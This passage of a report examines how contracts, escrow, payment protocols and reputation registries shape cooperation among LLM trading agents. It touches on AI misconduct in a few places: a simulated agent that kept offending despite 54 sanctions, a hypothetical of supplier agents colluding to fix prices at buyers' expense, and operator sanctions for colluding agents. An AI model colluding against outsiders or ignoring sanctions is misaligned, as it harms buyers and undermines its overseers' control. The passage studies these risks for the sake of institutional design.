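| Lost information | Delete the contract from buyers' memory but keep the deliveries | Buyers order less than the control group after enforcement, but more if they have forgotten the contract |
| Weakened motive | A platform imposes the contract on everyone | Suppliers cheat more and warn less after enforcement, even with new partners |
| Offence at control | Each buyer chooses whether to ask for the contract | Suppliers behave worse towards buyers that asked for it than under a platform's rule |
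| Better fallback | Agents can choose between informal deals and a contract for standard bearings | Informal deals decline in the second phase and recover in the third |
| Selection | Set *t* at 5 and replace low earners with copies of high earners | Honest suppliers become rarer, and clearing agents' memory doesn't bring them back |

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study of LLM agents with these three phases and a control group that never had enforcement, though one may exist elsewhere. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several studies of authority and sanctions among LLM agents and reported that none had examined whether compliance recovers after enforcement ends partway through a simulation.

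*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which used good examples instead of enforcement. Groups of ten played a public goods game for ten rounds. Some groups included one or two bots that always contributed everything, and others had none. The bots kept contributions from declining. Each LLM agent then played a single round with nine strangers and no bots. Agents that had played with bots generally contributed no more than those that had not, and the model they ran on was the best predictor of what they gave. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, since it gave more in the round with strangers if it had played with two bots in a group where everyone could see each other's contributions.

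Cooperation that the bots supported mostly failed to carry over to strangers, so the habits, good or bad, that agents form under contracts might not carry over either. But by the final round the agents had lost the record of earlier rounds and had only a summary of their beliefs. Agents that keep full records of their past dealings could behave differently.

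## Designing commitments for AI agents that leave room for norms

Companies already let AI agents spend money, although nobody yet knows how contracts affect the agents' informal cooperation. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in online, cites Mastercard's Agent Pay, which supports AI purchases in travel and retail. By late 2026, several groups were building systems to govern such purchases. Most of these systems produce evidence about a deal, and only escrow enforces the supplier's promise.

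### What the new systems enforce

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, proves that a person authorised a purchase. It now belongs to the FIDO Alliance, according to AP2's home page, *Agent Payments Protocol*. Suppose a manager at the bicycle maker wants an agent to buy bearings overnight. Under AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the manager first signs a set of limits, such as a maximum price, on a screen that no language model controls. The agent can then approve a purchase itself, but the seller and the payment companies must use ordinary code to check that the purchase fits the limits.

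AP2 therefore enforces the manager's limits on the agent, but not the supplier's promise to the manager. A supplier that ships soft steel can still get paid. The signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification doesn't cover how to resolve one.

The American Arbitration Association and a company called Integra Ledger maintain the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), which records what the two sides agreed. Before an agent pays, it retrieves the terms of the deal. A code calculated from their exact wording is recorded with the payment, and it no longer matches if anyone later changes a word. The parties can also choose which law applies and how to settle disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026) acknowledges that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable". LCP can prove which hardness test the bearing contract required,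 but not whether the bearings passed.

ERC-8004 is a standard for registries of AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. One registry gives each agent an identity, another stores feedback from clients, and a third is meant for independent checks of agents' work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the identity and feedback registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no live version of the registry for independent checks. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but few offered a service.

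| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that behaved like coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

*AgentValve* (2026) also cites the same research as finding that more than 98% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a buyer can't tell whether most reviewers ever dealt with the agent. An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a firm could sell the identity along with its good reviews. The registries identify agents and record opinions about them, but they don't enforce any terms.

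Escrow enforces terms, but the Legal Context Protocol requires neither escrow nor dispute-resolution programs. Both are optional parts of Integra's software, which an appendix to the standard describes. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) think that agents can use smart contracts much as people do. They think the main obstacle is that many agreements would need a reliable oracle.

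### Who pays when an agent breaks a contract

Software can form a contract but can't be liable for breaking it. Under Ohio's electronic transactions law (reproduced by the legal database Trellis), two parties' electronic agents can make a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. But AI has no legal personhood in the United States, so it can't own property or owe damages. Responsibility must fall on a user, developer, platform operator or other legal person, according to a Gamma Law analysis reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). If the supplier's agent ships soft steel, the buyer would normally claim against the supplier, which might then try to recover its loss from the agent's developer.

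The word "agent" can mislead here because in law it usually means someone with authority to act for another. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) endorses the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's view that an AI agent is a tool, not the legal agent of its developer or user. On this view, the AI agent's ability to operate independently is legally irrelevant, so a firm would struggle to disown a bad purchase by arguing that the software acted alone.

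Other countries may divide responsibility differently. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a United Nations text that countries can choose to adopt, has separate articles on who answers for an automated system's actions and on what happens when those actions are unexpected. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner were still drafting standard terms that businesses could use in May 2026 (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

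Because the firm pays any damages, they may not change how its agent behaves. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept offending. Its profile told it to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty. The researchers suggest that deterrence may depend more on the goals an agent is given than on the consequences it faces. A firm that has to pay damages can rewrite the agent's instructions or replace the agent, but only once it notices the problem.

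Separating what a firm commits to from what its agent knows might also help protect informal cooperation. A firm could accept liability for soft steel but leave the damages clause out of its agent's prompt, so that the clause couldn't make the agent treat the order as a potential dispute. This would need testing, and the agent would have no reason to avoid damages it didn't know about.

### Better markets or better agents

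In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of AI agents to emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They want people to design it deliberately instead. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse often attributed to automated trading. They suggest, among other things, a separate currency for agents, which might keep a crash among agents from spreading to the human economy. But no single actor controls how open such an economy is, so people would have to cooperate to design it.

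Chan and colleagues focus on shared infrastructure. They compare work on a model's own behaviour to driver training, and systems outside the model to traffic lights and roundabouts. Some of these systems, such as a way to undo an agent's mistakes, can benefit a single firm straight away. Others, such as a common form of ID for agents, are useful only if many firms adopt them.

The 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that researchers should test models together with the rules they work under, because agents that are individually well aligned can still do harm as a group. The paper concentrates on sanctions without calling for more punishment. It recommends that sanctions be proportional and reversible, and that researchers study how agents can repair relations afterwards.

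Huang and colleagues argue that agents must also be prosocial, because no realistic contract can cover everything that matters. They differ from the position paper by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues more in emphasis than in theory, since three of them (Huang, Truong and Jin) also worked on that paper.

Prosocial agents need good institutions to make them worth deploying. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that prosocial prompts and training help only when model providers and users decide to use them. In the packing example, a prosocial supplier spends an average of 0.5 per order on careful packing and saves the buyer 1.5. If the buyer can't recognise careful suppliers, the supplier's owner loses 0.5 per order. If the buyer can recognise them, it might pay 1 more per order, which would leave both sides 0.5 better off. Huang and colleagues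 recommend developing ways to certify that an agent is cooperative.

Designers can't assume that institutions that work for people will work for AI agents. Letting participants pay to punish each other raises contributions to a public good in human groups, but in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), it lowered them in four of the nine models compared.

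### Six design choices

The mechanisms of crowding out suggest six ways to design commitments, but the evidence from AI agents is thin.

| Design choice | Mechanism it addresses | Tests on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contract only on what can be verified | Agents stop cooperating on matters they wrongly think the contract covers | Partial: Wyse and colleagues compared code with natural-language contracts |
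| Let agents volunteer guarantees | A demand for a guarantee signals distrust | Indirect: Tewolde and colleagues' agents proposed contracts, but nobody demanded them |
| Record unsecured and enforced performance separately | Enforcement hides who is trustworthy | None in the experiments by Tewolde, Wyse or Huang and their colleagues |
| Keep some low-stakes dealings unsecured | Buyers never learn whom to trust | Indirect: Chen's agents learned from unsecured dealings, but had no contracts |
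| Make renegotiation easy | Rigid terms prevent leniency and preserve mistakes | Partial: Huang and colleagues' agents could renegotiate but seldom did |
| Avoid middling penalties | Protected buyers stop avoiding cheats | None in the same three sets of experiments |

A contract for bearings can cover hardness and delivery dates, which can both be measured. A vague clause about "proper care" might lead the agents to think the contract already covers packing. Wyse and colleagues' agents seem to have made this kind of mistake with natural-language contracts. But selfish agents cut back on whatever a narrow contract leaves out, as they did when Huang and colleagues let them slack on effort.

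Suppliers could advertise guarantees so that buyers don't have to ask for them. An early draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) has agents list the kinds of assurance they support, such as client feedback or checks by validators with money at stake. But once most suppliers offer a deposit, buyers will start to suspect those that don't, and offering one will no longer be voluntary in practice. The benefit may also be small, since it isn't clear that LLM agents react badly when buyers demand a guarantee.

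Separate records for secured and unsecured deals would help buyers considering an unsecured order. Suppose one supplier delivered honestly in 98 deals under escrow and cheated in its only two unsecured deals. Another delivered honestly in nine of ten unsecured deals. A combined score puts the first supplier ahead by 98% to 90%, although the second is much safer for an unsecured order. ERC-8004 reviews already allow two free-form labels, so a reviewer could mark each deal as secured or unsecured.

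The risk is that a good unsecured record becomes more valuable and so more tempting to fake. Posting 1,000 false reviews costs less than $3 at the median cost on Base. Proof of payment would help only a little, because a firm can pay itself. *AgentValve* proposes a limit based on the trust that honest agents extend to each other. A cheat can't increase the trust that honest agents have extended to its part of the network by creating more fake identities.

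Buyers can build a record of how suppliers behave without security only if they leave some orders unsecured. In the five-deal example, an unsecured order cost the buyer 3.5 in expected earnings compared with an enforced one. An order a tenth of the size would cost only 0.35. But a supplier would gain only 0.6 by cheating on it, so one who planned to cheat later might deliver in order to win a full-sized order. Delivery on a small order is therefore weaker evidence that a supplier can be trusted. The ERC-8004 draft recommends security in proportion to the value at risk, from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis, which could leave many small dealings unsecured.

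Small dealings can also let agents enforce good conduct themselves. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which LLM agents had reputations and could cut ties with defectors. The cooperation rate in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85.

Since agents may not renegotiate unprompted, a contract could expire after a few rounds unless both sides renew it. Payment systems can make renegotiation harder, because an AP2 approval applies to one exact purchase, and an agent acting alone can accept new terms only within its owner's limits. Easy renegotiation also weakens a commitment, since a penalty deters a supplier less if the supplier expects to negotiate its way out. Easy renegotiation may also favour owners with better agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable AI assistants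 negotiated better deals for their users.

A platform can accidentally set a penalty in the harmful middle range, which is between 4 and 6 in the trading game. If it holds a deposit of 7 but catches only 70% of cheating, the expected penalty is 4.9. To deter cheating at that detection rate, it would need a deposit of about 8.6 or more, which might exclude small suppliers. The platform would also have to keep adjusting the deposit because incentives erode as participants adapt to them, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out.

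Alternatively, the platform could pay the forfeited deposit to someone other than the buyer. A buyer that gets none of the deposit will keep avoiding known cheats, even if the expected penalty is 5. But it also bears the whole loss when a supplier cheats, so it will order from a stranger only if it believes more than 40% of suppliers are honest.

### Norms that hurt outsiders

Agents can also cooperate informally at the expense of people outside their group. Suppose two bearing suppliers' agents agree to keep prices high, and each earns 10 a round. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 once, then they compete and each earns 4 a round. These are the supplier's payoffs in the repeated trading game, so the agreement can last if both agents have a *d* of at least 0.5. Courts generally won't enforce price-fixing, so the agents have to rely on memory, reputation and the threat of retaliation,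 and buyers pay more when these are stronger.

Crowding out would help the buyers in this case. If better contracts let the suppliers earn 8 each when they compete, the price agreement holds only if *d* is at least 0.75. But contracts can also support collusion. A smart contract could fine the suppliers for undercutting each other, and it wouldn't check whether their agreement is legal. Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation between agents could harm people outside the group, including those less able to use the same technology.

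*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes several sanctions for agents caught colluding. An operator could disable their communication channels, remove their access to shared memory or exclude them for a fixed period. The first two sanctions would also make it harder for agents to warn each other about delays or cheats. An operator might do less damage by blocking private messages between competing suppliers and leaving their channels to buyers open, though buyers can collude as well.

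Agents that profit from a norm are poorly placed to judge whether it should be kept. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that legitimate human authority should decide on collective objectives and acceptable risks. A regulator or platform judging a norm among suppliers' agents would have to look at its effect on buyers. For example, an early warning costs the supplier 1 and saves the buyer 3, while a price agreement moves money from buyers to suppliers and may stop some buyers from ordering at all.
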